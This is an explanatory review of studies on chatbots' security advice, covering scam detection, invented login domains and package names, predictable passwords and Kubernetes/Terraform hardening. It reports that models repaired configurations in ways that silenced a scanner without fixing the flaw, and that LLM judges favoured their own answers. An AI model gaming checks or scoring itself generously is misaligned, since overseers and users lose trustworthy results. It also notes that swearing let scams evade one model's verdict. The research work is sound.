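Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied this group in more detail in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. They collected questions from Reddit, Quora and interviews with survivors, and two researchers rated the answers of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, were made for survivors of partner abuse, and a US domestic violence hotline recommends Ruth.

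The researchers rated 81% of the answers as ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked a critical safety warning, even though the prompts had stressed the survivor's safety. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, GPT recommended a VPN, which doesn't help because spyware runs on the phone and can read messages before the VPN encrypts them.

The 81% is not comparable with HelpBench's 14%, because it comes from harder questions, a single gap was enough to make an answer incomplete, and the general models date from 2024 and early 2025. But HelpBench found the same omission in later models. Vague questions can't be the whole explanation, because some of the questions mentioned an abuser.

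### Checklists and biased judges

Kim and colleagues got more positive results. They selected 270 prompts that asked for advice, 30 on each subject, and gave each one to five models ten times. GPT 5.5-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted checklists of points that a good answer should cover, and two researchers merged the drafts. Three LLM judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 7 or more means at least "good".

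| Model | Average score | Prompts scoring 7 or more | Judge: Claude | Judge: Gemini | Judge: GPT | Prompts with consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 8.27 | 9.04 | 8.71 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 8.20 | 9.11 | 8.24 | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.32 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 7.49 | 8.37 | 7.85 | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 6.34 | 6.84 | 6.94 | 97.4% |

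The weakest answers failed mostly because of factual errors. Llama 4 wrote that Google Workspace, Google's office software for companies, could delete inactive accounts automatically, which is false according to Google's own guide. It also confused "dox" (to publish someone's private details) with the antibiotic doxycycline. The comparison is a little unfair to the two open models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, because only the commercial models had web search. Search might matter more than the choice of model for questions about a particular product feature.

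Kim and colleagues planned to use GPT 5.5 as the only judge, but noticed that it gave its own answers the highest marks. Gemini also rated its own answers highest, though by a tiny margin, while Claude rated GPT's answers slightly above its own. To reduce the bias, the researchers averaged the three judges' scores.

Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because a third of each commercial model's score still comes from its own judging. A stricter check compares each pair of these models using only the third as judge. Claude ranks GPT just ahead of Gemini, and Gemini ranks GPT ahead of Claude, so GPT stays first. But GPT ranks Claude ahead of Gemini, the reverse of their order in the averages. All three judges put Qwen 3 well behind and Llama 4 last, so only the order of the top three is in doubt.

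The judges also differ in how strict they are. Gemini gave Claude's answers 8.84 on average, and Claude gave the same answers 8.24. A stricter set of judges would have produced a lower figure than "98% of prompts scored at least 7". On requests for help getting round a website's restrictions, GPT judged that Llama 4 had wrongly helped in five runs out of ten, while Gemini counted three such runs and Claude one.

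Kim and colleagues point out that if a checklist misses something important, an answer that includes it gets no credit. Gaps in a checklist can also inflate scores. If GPT and Claude both tend to overlook a certain danger, it may be missing from both the checklist they drafted and the answers they give, and the score will still be high. The two researchers who reviewed the drafts may have caught some of these gaps, but adding a missing item is harder than removing a bad one.

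HelpBench relies less on models for its standards, because experts revised every rubric and the judge only applied them. Meiklejohn and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with their own on 450 answers. The correlation was 0.96 for factual items and 0.78 for delivery, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The result for facts is very good, although a judge that was a bit too generous throughout could still have a high correlation. Most of the researchers work for Google, whose model was the judge, but an OpenAI model scored highest.

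### Consistent and wrong

Kim and colleagues counted a model's ten answers to a prompt as consistent if the comparisons between them averaged above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4, the weakest model, gave consistent answers to 263 of 270 prompts, the most of any model, but GPT 5.5, the best model, was almost as consistent, with 262.

Some users ask a question twice to see whether the answer changes. If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong or incomplete, but a repeated answer is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model may make the same mistake about Google Workspace every time.

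High scores don't guarantee consistency either. The two Claude answers about HTTPS that contradicted each other both scored 9 or more. One of them stated that HTTPS guarantees only encryption, but its advice to check that the domain name is exactly right is useful only because HTTPS also confirms that the browser has reached the owner of that name.

Following either answer would have kept a user safe, but the contradiction might bother someone who saw both. Kim and colleagues worry that conflicting advice makes people less careful.

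### What the tests leave out

Wrong menu steps were the most common content error in the 2024 study, but HelpBench leaves out version-dependent questions, so it can't show how much chatbots have improved at giving directions. Some results suggest that product details are still a weakness. HelpBench scores were lowest for moderation tools, where the answer often depends on what a particular platform allows, and most models in Kim and colleagues' test did worst on platform rules and harassment. Web search should help with current menus, but neither study measured how much.

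HelpBench questions also had to make sense on their own, in fewer than 1,000 characters and without a screenshot. Real people with a suspicious pop-up often send a picture of it or leave out the detail that matters. All the tests used single questions, so they did not measure whether a chatbot asks for missing information or gives in when a user insists that a scam is genuine. Kim and colleagues found that only ten of 171 security prompts, taken from 100 conversations, depended on earlier messages. Single questions are therefore a reasonable way to study what people ask, but they are less informative about how well a long conversation goes.

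The tests were also all in English, although only about half of the conversations in WildChat are. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards against harmful requests tend to be slightly weaker in other languages. That result is about refusals, and the accuracy of security advice could differ more or less between languages. The paper also reports that people still need to check LLM judges, especially where the harm is subtle. Omitting a warning about a violent partner is an example of subtle harm.

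These studies barely cover some of the errors with the worst consequences, such as a chatbot giving a wrong login address or generating a weak password.

### Compared with advice from people

None of these studies had people answer the same questions as the chatbots, so nobody knows what an experienced adviser would score on HelpBench. A partial comparison is already possible, because the questions came from Reddit, where other users could reply. Meiklejohn and colleagues say their rubrics rarely drew on advice from Reddit because of its "limited utility and accuracy", but they didn't score the replies. Scoring them with the same rubrics would make it much clearer whether 82% is good.

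The existing evidence suggests that chatbots are better at deciding what to put first than the professionals in Redmiles and colleagues' study, who did it badly. The judge in HelpBench found that 75% to 92% of answers, depending on the model, began with the most important information. The judge sometimes gave credit for a confident mistake, as in the answer about the encrypted vault, so the true figures are probably lower. The chatbots also had an easier task, because each question told them what the person was worried about.

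It is less clear that chatbot answers are easier to understand than web pages. Readers did not even partially comprehend nearly half of the web pages, but nobody tested HelpBench answers on readers in the same way. When Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues showed chatbot answers to 114 survivors of abuse, some found them "overwhelmingly long" or difficult to follow.

Harmful advice is the hardest thing to compare between web pages and chatbots. About 3% of web pages with advice contained a recommendation that most professionals called harmful. In HelpBench, experts listed the mistakes a model was likely to make on each question, and models made 7% to 13% of them. No one checked the web pages for mistakes of this kind. Web advice also counted as harmful only if it would harm a typical user, whereas the worst chatbot answers were harmful to particular people.

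A current commercial chatbot is probably at least as good as the pages a search would find for explaining what HTTPS does or judging whether a message looks like a scam. For the steps in a settings menu, the company's own help page is still safer. People living with an abuser have a harder choice, because chatbots do badly on their questions and the best human advice is scarce. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that help survivors with technology. Most other survivors rely on search engines and forums, where earlier researchers also found incomplete and unsafe advice.

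## Checking a message, finding a login page and making a password

People who ask a chatbot whether a text from their bank is real, where to log in or what password to use will probably act on the answer within a minute, and they may lose money or an account because of one wrong answer. A muddled explanation of HTTPS does little harm. The models did best on scams in HelpBench, but a rubric score doesn't show how often a chatbot mistakes a scam for a genuine message.

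### Judging a message

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) collected 175,430 scam messages from Reddit and asked four models whether each one looked like a scam. The models could reply only "scam" or "not scam." To count false alarms, the paper asked the same question about harmless conversations from a public collection of chats.

GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless texts as scams. Mistral Fraud, a model trained specifically to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless texts.

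The models were good at recognising fake postal and road-toll notices, which tend to follow templates. They did worst on "wrong number" scams, where a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person and starts a friendly conversation. A first message like "Hi Anna, are we still on for Sunday?" contains nothing fraudulent, because the scam only starts once the victim replies. GPT-5's service also rejected nearly 4% of the scams without judging them because of content such as swearing, so a scammer could avoid a verdict by adding swear words.

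The 0.5% false alarm rate probably understates the rate in everyday use, because the clean messages were small talk, which looks nothing like a bank notice. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*. Their 2,742 examples came from Reddit, image searches and crowdworkers, whom they had asked for screenshots of legitimate messages. They tested nine models, none newer than 2024. The best, OpenAI's o1, recognised 92% of the scams but only 58% of the clean messages. About 70% of the messages it labelled clean were in fact clean.

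The researchers also had a third label, "uncertain", for messages that even experts couldn't judge without more information, such as the sender's address. It applied to 436 (about a third) of the 1,270 Reddit posts, which all came from people asking whether something was a scam. A firm verdict on those 436 posts from the text alone would be a guess, however good the model. o1 gave that label to only 23% of the uncertain messages in the full set.

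When Topcuoglu and colleagues included a website-rating service's verdicts on links in the prompt, GPT-4o caught 49% of the scams instead of 88%. One possible reason is that such services have little data on new scam sites. The Reddit study checked 31,288 links from scam messages against VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 antivirus engines. No engine had ever analysed 22,344 of them, and 64% of the rest had never triggered a warning.

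### What "not a scam" is worth

How far to trust a reassuring answer depends on what share of the messages people ask about are scams. Of the Reddit posts that experts could settle, 716 (86%) were scams and 118 were clean. People who post there may be more suspicious than people who ask a chatbot, so the table also shows a share of 50%. The last row uses 1% to represent an inbox where a filter checks every message. Each row applies Llama 3.3's error rates to 1,000 messages.

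| Share that are scams | Scams called "not a scam" | Genuine messages called "not a scam" | Chance that "not a scam" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 59 | 139 | 30% |
| 50% | 35 | 498 | 6.5% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 985 | 0.07% |

The same model is very reliable on an ordinary inbox but quite unreliable on the messages people worry about. At GPT-5's miss rate, a model in the 86% row would miss 162 scams and correctly identify at most 140 genuine messages as safe, so more than half of its reassurances would be wrong.

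A missed scam also costs far more than a false alarm. If falling for a scam costs $500 on average, and calling the bank to check takes ten minutes, worth $1.67 at $10 an hour, then the call is worth making whenever the chance of a scam is above about 1 in 300. Only the last row of the table shows a lower chance, and it describes messages that nobody was worried about.

False alarms do some harm too, because a person who ignores a real fraud warning from their bank may lose money. Calling the bank guards against both trusting a fake message and ignoring a real one.

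A chatbot's warning about a message is worth heeding, but its reassurance is not a good reason to go ahead. It is safer to contact the supposed sender without using anything in the message. A bank can be reached through the number on the back of the card or the app already on the phone, and a relative who writes from a "new number" can be called on the old one. The podcast of AARP, the US organisation for older people, similarly advises people who get unexpected phone calls to hang up and call back on a number they know is valid. With a stranger there is no such number, and the simplest rule is never to send money to someone known only through messages.

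### Finding a login page

For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), the security firm Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as a customer who had lost a bookmark might. The answers contained 131 different hostnames (full site names such as login.example.com) under 97 domains (such as example.com). Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive.

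Netcraft's test doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own, because the researchers counted each domain once, however often it came up. If a model gave a bank's real address nine times and an invented one once, half of the domains counted would be wrong, but only a tenth of the users would be misled. The test does show that the models invented addresses in reply to ordinary questions. Credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies, probably because their addresses appear less often in training text.

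The risk from an invented address depends on which part is invented. If a chatbot adds a made-up page to a bank's real domain, the customer will only get an error message from the bank's own site, because nobody else can use that domain. But if the domain itself is made up, such as the bank's name followed by "-login.com", anyone can register it for a few dollars. A criminal can ask a chatbot the questions a customer would ask, note which of the suggested domains nobody owns, register one and put a copy of the bank's login page there. The next customer to get that address from the chatbot may type in their password. Robert Duncan of Netcraft warns of this in Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025). Filters that block sites with a bad record won't help much, because a newly registered domain has no record.

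Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied this on a much larger scale in 2026. It gave two small models from 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, about 37% of which did not exist. The researchers designed the prompts to make the models invent addresses, for example by asking for the administrators' page of a postal service's online shop, so 37% is not the error rate an ordinary user would see.

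Unit 42 says that about 250,000 of the invented domains were available to register, but its own breakdown suggests fewer. Of the 809,455 addresses that didn't exist, only 10.8%, or fewer than 90,000, had an unregistered domain. The rest were made-up pages or subdomains of existing domains.

Criminals registered some of the domain names the models invented. On 18 February 2026 the models produced a domain that combined a national postal service's name with "post-app". On 10 April someone registered it and put up a site that copied the service's branding and offered a malicious Android app. Another invented domain became a fake postal marketplace 23 days after the models first produced it.

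These cases don't prove that criminals get their ideas from chatbots. A person could easily think of adding "business" to a bank's name, and in one case the criminal had registered such a name 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. How the criminal chose the name makes no difference to the user.

Chatbots that search the web can also make this mistake. According to Netcraft, when the AI search engine Perplexity was asked about Wells Fargo's login page, its top link was a fake page hosted on Google's free website service. More recently, the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against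 it.

It is safer to type the address printed on a bank card or statement, or to use an existing bookmark or app. A password manager provides another check that requires no knowledge of web addresses. It stores each password with the site's domain and normally offers to fill it in only on that domain. If it offers nothing on a page that looks like the usual login page, the user should leave.

### Finding a support number

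Wrong phone numbers have a different cause, as AI assistants mostly copy numbers from web pages rather than inventing them. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven assistants 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The assistants gave a number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers matched the brand's own customer service page. When an answer cited a source, the number was on the cited page 93% of the time, and 59% of the cited pages belonged to third parties, such as directories and complaint sites.

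The other 36% were not all scams. IHG, the hotel company, has several numbers, so a chatbot may give one that works but isn't on the page Seer checked. The agency also reports scores for individual assistants, from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. These must measure something different from the 64% average, because an average can't be lower than the lowest score in it.

Some of the copied numbers belong to criminals. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) reports that the summaries above Google's search results repeatedly showed fraudulent support numbers and that victims lost money. In one case from Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, a customer of the Indian delivery service Swiggy Instamart called a number, and the person who answered asked them to share their screen and accept a money request. Instamart has no support number,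 only chat. The problem persisted in October 2026, when *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) described travellers who had lost thousands of dollars to fake call centres. These call centres plant pages to get their numbers into the results.

Asking a chatbot to confirm a phone number is no better. Willison (2024) discusses a case from that year in which Meta's own assistant told a man that a scammer's number was a real Facebook support line.

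The common advice to get the number from the company's website only works for people who can find the real website. It is safer to take the number from something the customer had before the problem arose, such as a bank card, a bill or a booking confirmation. Scamicide (2026), a website about scams, adds that criminals buy numbers one digit away from real ones, so it helps to save the right number as a contact. It also warns against asking Siri or Alexa, because they read out whatever comes first in the search results.

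### Making a password

A password is strong if an attacker needs a very large number of guesses to find it. The usual measure is bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses, so 20 bits means about a million guesses. If a generator picks each character at random from 70 letters, digits and symbols, each character adds log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits.

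A language model favours the characters that its training makes likely to come next, even when asked to produce something random. For *Vibe Password Generation*, researchers at the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each in a new conversation. The passwords looked random, with capitals, digits and symbols, but 52% began with "G" and 18% with "k".

The entropy of a character is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all possible characters, where p is how often each one occurs. "G" contributes 0.49 bits, "k" 0.45, and the rarer ones bring the total to 2.08, about a third of the 6.13 bits of a random character. Irregular did this calculation for each position and got about 27 bits for the whole password.

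Suppose an attacker has stolen a website's stored passwords and can test a billion guesses a second. Trying every possibility would take about a seventh of a second for a password with 27 bits of entropy and about ten trillion years for one with 98. The attack would be much slower if the site stored its passwords in a form that takes longer to test. An attacker who had to guess through a login page that blocks repeated attempts could not guess at anything like this speed.

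Even 27 bits is an overestimate, because the sum treats each character as independent of the others. The same password came up in 18 of the 50 runs. An attacker who tried it first would be right 36% of the time.

Irregular used GPT-5.2's own probabilities for each character to estimate that a password from the model had about 20 bits of entropy. The password would have had more than 120 bits if it were random. The model assigned a 99.7% probability to the fifteenth character being a 2.

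A person can't see the problem by looking at one of these passwords, and strength meters don't detect it either. The password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's at about 100 bits, because such tools estimate strength from the mix of characters and don't account for patterns in the model's output. Turning up the model's randomness setting doesn't help much. At the highest setting Claude allows, its most common password still came up twice in ten tries.

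A reader of Schneier's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) commented that the problem seemed fixable, since a good model could learn to call the computer's own random generator. Some assistants already do this, but not consistently. Claude Code, a programming assistant that can run commands, usually called the generator when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up itself when asked to "suggest" one. Administrators may not notice model-made passwords, because these assistants also write them into configuration files while setting up a database. Irregular searched public code on GitHub for fragments typical of such passwords and found dozens of matches.

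Irregular doesn't report any break-ins that used these patterns, and a model-made password used for one account is probably still better than an old one used everywhere. But a password manager's generator is a better choice because it gives every character the same chance of being picked, using randomness that the operating system collects from unpredictable hardware events. It is also free, just as quick, and saves the password for the user.

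For the few passwords that people have to remember, such as the one for their password manager, dice work well. Rolling five dice picks one of 7,776 numbered words from a published list. Each word adds 12.9 bits of entropy, so six words give about 78. Anyone who has used a password generated by a chatbot should replace it, and administrators should replace any that an assistant wrote into a configuration file.

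## Configuration and hardening instructions

Administrators also ask chatbots for configurations, the settings files that control how software runs. They often want to harden a system, which means changing its settings to give attackers fewer ways in. Software applies a configuration as written, so a small mistake can expose a service or stop it. But administrators can test much of the answer before relying on it, which is harder with most security advice.

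Kubernetes, for example, runs programs on a cluster of machines, and an administrator describes each program in a text file. This part of a file describes the program behind an online shop:

```yaml
containers:
  - name: shop
    image: shop-web:2.4
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
```

The last two lines stop the program from gaining more rights than it started with and make its own files read-only, so an intruder can't replace them. If a chatbot puts these lines one level too high, the Kubernetes command-line tool normally rejects the file, which is annoying but harmless. If the chatbot leaves them out, Kubernetes accepts the file and the shop runs without the protection. If the shop saves customers' pictures among its own files, both lines are correct and secure, but uploads stop working.

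### Repairing Kubernetes files

For *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026), Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied collected 10,000 Kubernetes files from public GitHub projects, 1,000 for each year from 2015 to 2024, and kept only files in a valid format. They ran three scanners (Datree, Snyk and kube-score), which compare a file with a list of known mistakes, and merged the duplicate reports. This left 14,375 errors, 60% of low severity and 1.5% of high severity. Typical errors were missing memory limits and programs with more rights than they need. The paper reports 13,495 errors for its repair test, also on 10,000 files, and doesn't explain the difference.

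The researchers asked six models to correct the files with three levels of context. At the first level, a model received only the faulty file. At the second, it also received the type of error, such as "TLS not enforced". At the third, it also received a description of the error and its risks. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added Kubecurity, their own program, which uses fixed rules to make a file match the official Kubernetes format.

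| Model | File only | With error type | With description | With Kubecurity | New errors, with error type | New errors, with Kubecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 98.6% | 519 | 79 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 514 | 91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.4% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 97.5% | 306 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 97.0% | 507 | 46 |
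| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.7% | 83.7% | 86.1% | 98.0% | 224 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.8% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 94.0% | 308 | 127 |

The paper's abstract gives 89.06% as the best result for a model alone and 98.50% for a model with Kubecurity. These figures leave out GPT-5.4, which did slightly better in both settings.

Telling the model what the error was helped far more than using a better model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, came within three points of GPT-5.4 when both were told what to fix. The first column corresponds to an administrator who pastes in a file and asks "Is this secure?", and the second and third to one who runs a scanner first and pastes in its report.

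The first column probably understates what the models can do. Between 30% and 61% of the answers in that experiment were not readable as Kubernetes files, compared with 1% to 5% when the prompt named the error. A model can't learn the file format from a label of a few words, so the prompts may have differed in some other way too.

If the percentages refer to the 13,495 errors, GPT-5.4 introduced about one new error for every 23 it fixed when given the error type, and one for every 168 with Kubecurity. Ghorab and colleagues also report that descriptions reduced the number of new errors, but their table doesn't support this. For five of the six models, the counts with a description are identical to the counts with the file alone. GPT-5.4's counts are 392 with a description and 391 without, so somebody probably copied one column into the other.

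### When the scanner finds nothing

Ghorab and colleagues counted a file as corrected if it had a valid format and the three scanners no longer reported any problems. A file can pass this test and still not work. For example, scanners report the label `shop-web:latest` because different machines may run different versions. The fix is to name a version, but the file doesn't show which versions exist. If a model writes `shop-web:1.0` and nobody has published that version, the cluster can't download the program. A model can also add a missing memory limit, but only someone who has seen how much memory the shop uses on a busy day knows whether 256 MB is enough, and Kubernetes stops a program that exceeds its limit.

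A repaired file can also be as insecure as before. For example, the paper recommends replacing a plain-text password with a separate password store or base64 encoding. Base64 only rewrites the password in other characters, so anyone who can read the file can decode it in a second.

Kubecurity might hide such problems. It deletes sections that don't fit the official format and fills in missing fields with default values, so a file with a misspelled security section could come out valid but without that section. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that a repaired file will behave on a real cluster as it did before.

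In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) had people check whether models' repairs fixed the underlying flaw. They gave three models a file for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services, along with one finding from the scanner Checkov, and asked for the smallest change that would fix it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the finding in 83.3% of 96 repairs, but only 10.4% of the repaired files passed every Checkov test. The lower figure is less concerning because the prompt also told the model to leave the rest of the file alone.

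The judges found that 10 of 14 repairs to real-world files silenced the scanner but left the flaw in place. Nine of these involved the same flaw, a permission policy with an asterisk that gave access to every resource. Gemini moved the asterisk to a position that Checkov's rule doesn't cover. GPT-4o left the flaw in place in 9 of 14 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.

False repairs are probably much rarer overall. All 23 of Gemini's repairs to files with a planted flaw were genuine. Many other real-world files had failed to load in the test because they depended on missing parts. When the researchers supplied substitutes for them, the judges could assess 31 more repairs, of which 28 were genuine and three visibly failed. In total, 10 of 68 repairs were false, nearly all for one Checkov rule.

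### Learning from what a program does

In *KubeGuard*, Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues (2025) gave models summaries of a cluster's logs and asked them to write or tighten the rules for what each program may do and which others it may contact. The logs are useful because they show what a program has used, and a configuration file doesn't record what it needs. A person reviews the proposed rules before applying them.

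They scored the results by precision, the share of a model's changes that were right, and recall, the share of the necessary changes that it made. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4o's F1 score was 1.00 for writing new access rules and between 0.93 and 0.96 on the other four tasks. Its recall for new network rules was 0.926, so about 7% of the necessary rules were missing or incomplete, and each gap could block traffic that the program needs. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a company's own computer, had F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.81.

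The tests used two demonstration shops with simulated customers, and the researchers took the correct answers from the same kind of logs that the models saw. If a real shop ran its accounts on the last day of each month, a log from the first week wouldn't show the permission that this job needs. A model could leave out that permission and still get a perfect score, but the job would fail three weeks later.

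### Writing a configuration from scratch

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on writing Terraform files for 17 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Between 79% and 85% of the files from the three commercial models passed Terraform's format check. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's files failed because they used syntax that Amazon's plug-in for Terraform no longer accepts. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote two components that each needed the other to exist first.

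Files that passed the format check were rarely secure unless the prompt asked for security. When the prompt didn't mention it, none of the commercial models' files passed the security scanner Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy, another scanner. When the prompt listed the exact rules, 124 of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed Trivy and 31 passed Checkov. GPT-5.4 did worse with the exact rules than with general security guidance (24 files passed Trivy, compared with 51) because it tried more complicated set-ups and got the connections wrong. It did much better when given the scanners' reports on its own files, and 61% of the rewritten files passed Trivy.

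A file that fails Checkov isn't always insecure. The two rules the files broke most often require notifications about changes to stored data and a copy of the storage in another region. A bank may want both, but a small company may reasonably decide not to pay for them.

Models that aren't given the rules also do worse than people. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model set-ups and on 634 templates written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per component, such as a server or a storage area. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one component and 1.4 for files with 20 or more, where the difference could be due to chance.

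52 of Shaw's 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with its remote login port open, so many findings show only that the model followed instructions. Without those tasks, the models' files still had 2.4 to 3.9 times as many findings as the human templates. Those templates came from three public collections of reference and production-style files, whose authors may be more careful than a typical administrator.

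The comparison reverses when the model gets a checklist. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on writing files for Ansible, a tool that configures servers automatically. The files had to set up two common server programs, Tomcat and MongoDB. When the prompt included the Center for Internet Security's hardening rules, Claude Opus 4's files met 20 of 21 rules for Tomcat and all seven for MongoDB. The best files from a public library of human work met five for Tomcat and three for MongoDB, though the people who wrote them may not have been trying to meet the rules.

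Twelve of the 16 models failed to produce working files that followed the rules. Without the rules, none of the models used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords. Each model had only one attempt at each task, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Konala and colleagues also asked each model whether its code followed any standards. Seven models named suitable standards, but their code scored slightly lower on security (0.599 out of 1) than code from the six that answered no (0.618). A chatbot's claim that its configuration follows best practice is therefore weak evidence that the configuration is secure.

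### Hardened servers, firewalls and encryption

In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) let models harden Linux servers themselves, using the US military's published checklist. In each test, one copy of a model proposed a fix and two more copies reviewed it. After the change, a scanner checked whether the problem was gone, with up to three attempts allowed per problem. The best model fixed 110 of 150 problems (73%) on the largest test machine but only four of 13 on the smallest. All six models were fairly small, and most were open, so larger commercial models might do better.

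Models also need error messages when they write rules for detecting network attacks. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), 1,863 of 2,871 such rules had valid syntax. In one scenario, more than half of the valid rules became valid only after the model received error messages.

Firewalls decide what traffic may enter a network. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a system in which an administrator states a firewall policy in plain words and a model turns it into settings. A simulator then checks that the syntax is valid and that everything the settings refer to exists. These checks catch a rule that refers to a nonexistent network, but not a valid rule that opens the wrong port because the model misunderstood the request.

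None of these evaluations tested the encryption settings of a web server. The public examples a model could learn from are often old. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) collected 8,443 Nginx files from GitHub, and 2,919 of them came from archived projects. Search results are no better, since few of the recipes Simoiu and colleagues graded earned an A. An administrator doesn't need a chatbot for this task, because Mozilla's free generator writes the settings for a given server version.

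There is even less evidence about administrators who work with a chatbot. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), Microsoft tested its own assistant on questions about failed sign-ins and the effects of device policies. A trial like this can show whether an assistant helps people diagnose problems, but not whether the settings they then apply are safe.

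### Install commands for packages that don't exist

Set-up instructions often include a command such as `pip install` or `npm install`, which downloads a package of code from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Anyone can publish there, and nobody reviews a first upload. Chatbots sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name, just as they can register an invented web address. Anyone who then gets that name from a chatbot and runs the command installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

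Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and found rates from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was at 4.8%, so at least one open model has caught up with the commercial ones.

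Small open models still invent packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the smallest DeepSeek coding model invented 39% of the packages it named. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that models running on a user's own computer invented packages in up to 10% of routine requests and in 40% to 73% of requests designed to provoke it. This matters for companies that run a small model themselves to keep their configurations private.

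The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 distinct package names. All five models produced 104 of these, so one malicious package could reach users of several chatbots. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. If the models suggest registered names about as often as the others, roughly one package mention in 2,000 is a name that somebody later registered, and most of those packages may be harmless. The risk from a single install command is therefore small, but a malicious package can take over the machine. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware.

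Checking that a package exists is not enough, because a wrong name is dangerous when somebody has registered it. Raj and Sahu's detector also examines the name and the package's public details. An administrator can reduce the risk by copying the install command from the software's official documentation. The name that correct code imports can differ from the name of the package to install. For example, a program that contains `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, and `pip install cv2` would fetch whatever somebody had registered as `cv2`.

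### Checking a configuration before using it

Suppose the online shop's file lacks the two security lines and specifies `shop-web:latest`. The administrator should run a scanner first, since models repair a named error far better than one they have to find. The request to the chatbot should include the scanner's report, the file with any passwords removed, the Kubernetes version and facts the file doesn't show, such as that the shop runs version 2.4, saves pictures in `/data/uploads` and uses up to 400 MB of memory on busy days.

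The administrator should also ask what attack each changed line prevents and what the change might break. If the chatbot answers that read-only files will stop the shop from saving anything, the administrator can see that the pictures need separate, writable storage. The explanation may be wrong, but it gives the administrator something specific to look up.

The Kubernetes documentation for the cluster's version shows whether each setting exists, where it belongs and what happens without it. The command `kubectl diff` lists what the new file would change on the cluster. Any change the administrator didn't ask for needs to be explained or removed.

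Next, the administrator runs the scanner again and checks for both old and new findings. A second scanner is worth the few extra minutes, since 93 of Claude Opus 4's 134 Terraform files passed Trivy but failed Checkov. The administrator should still read the repaired lines, because the false repairs in *TerraProbe* also cleared the scanner's warnings.

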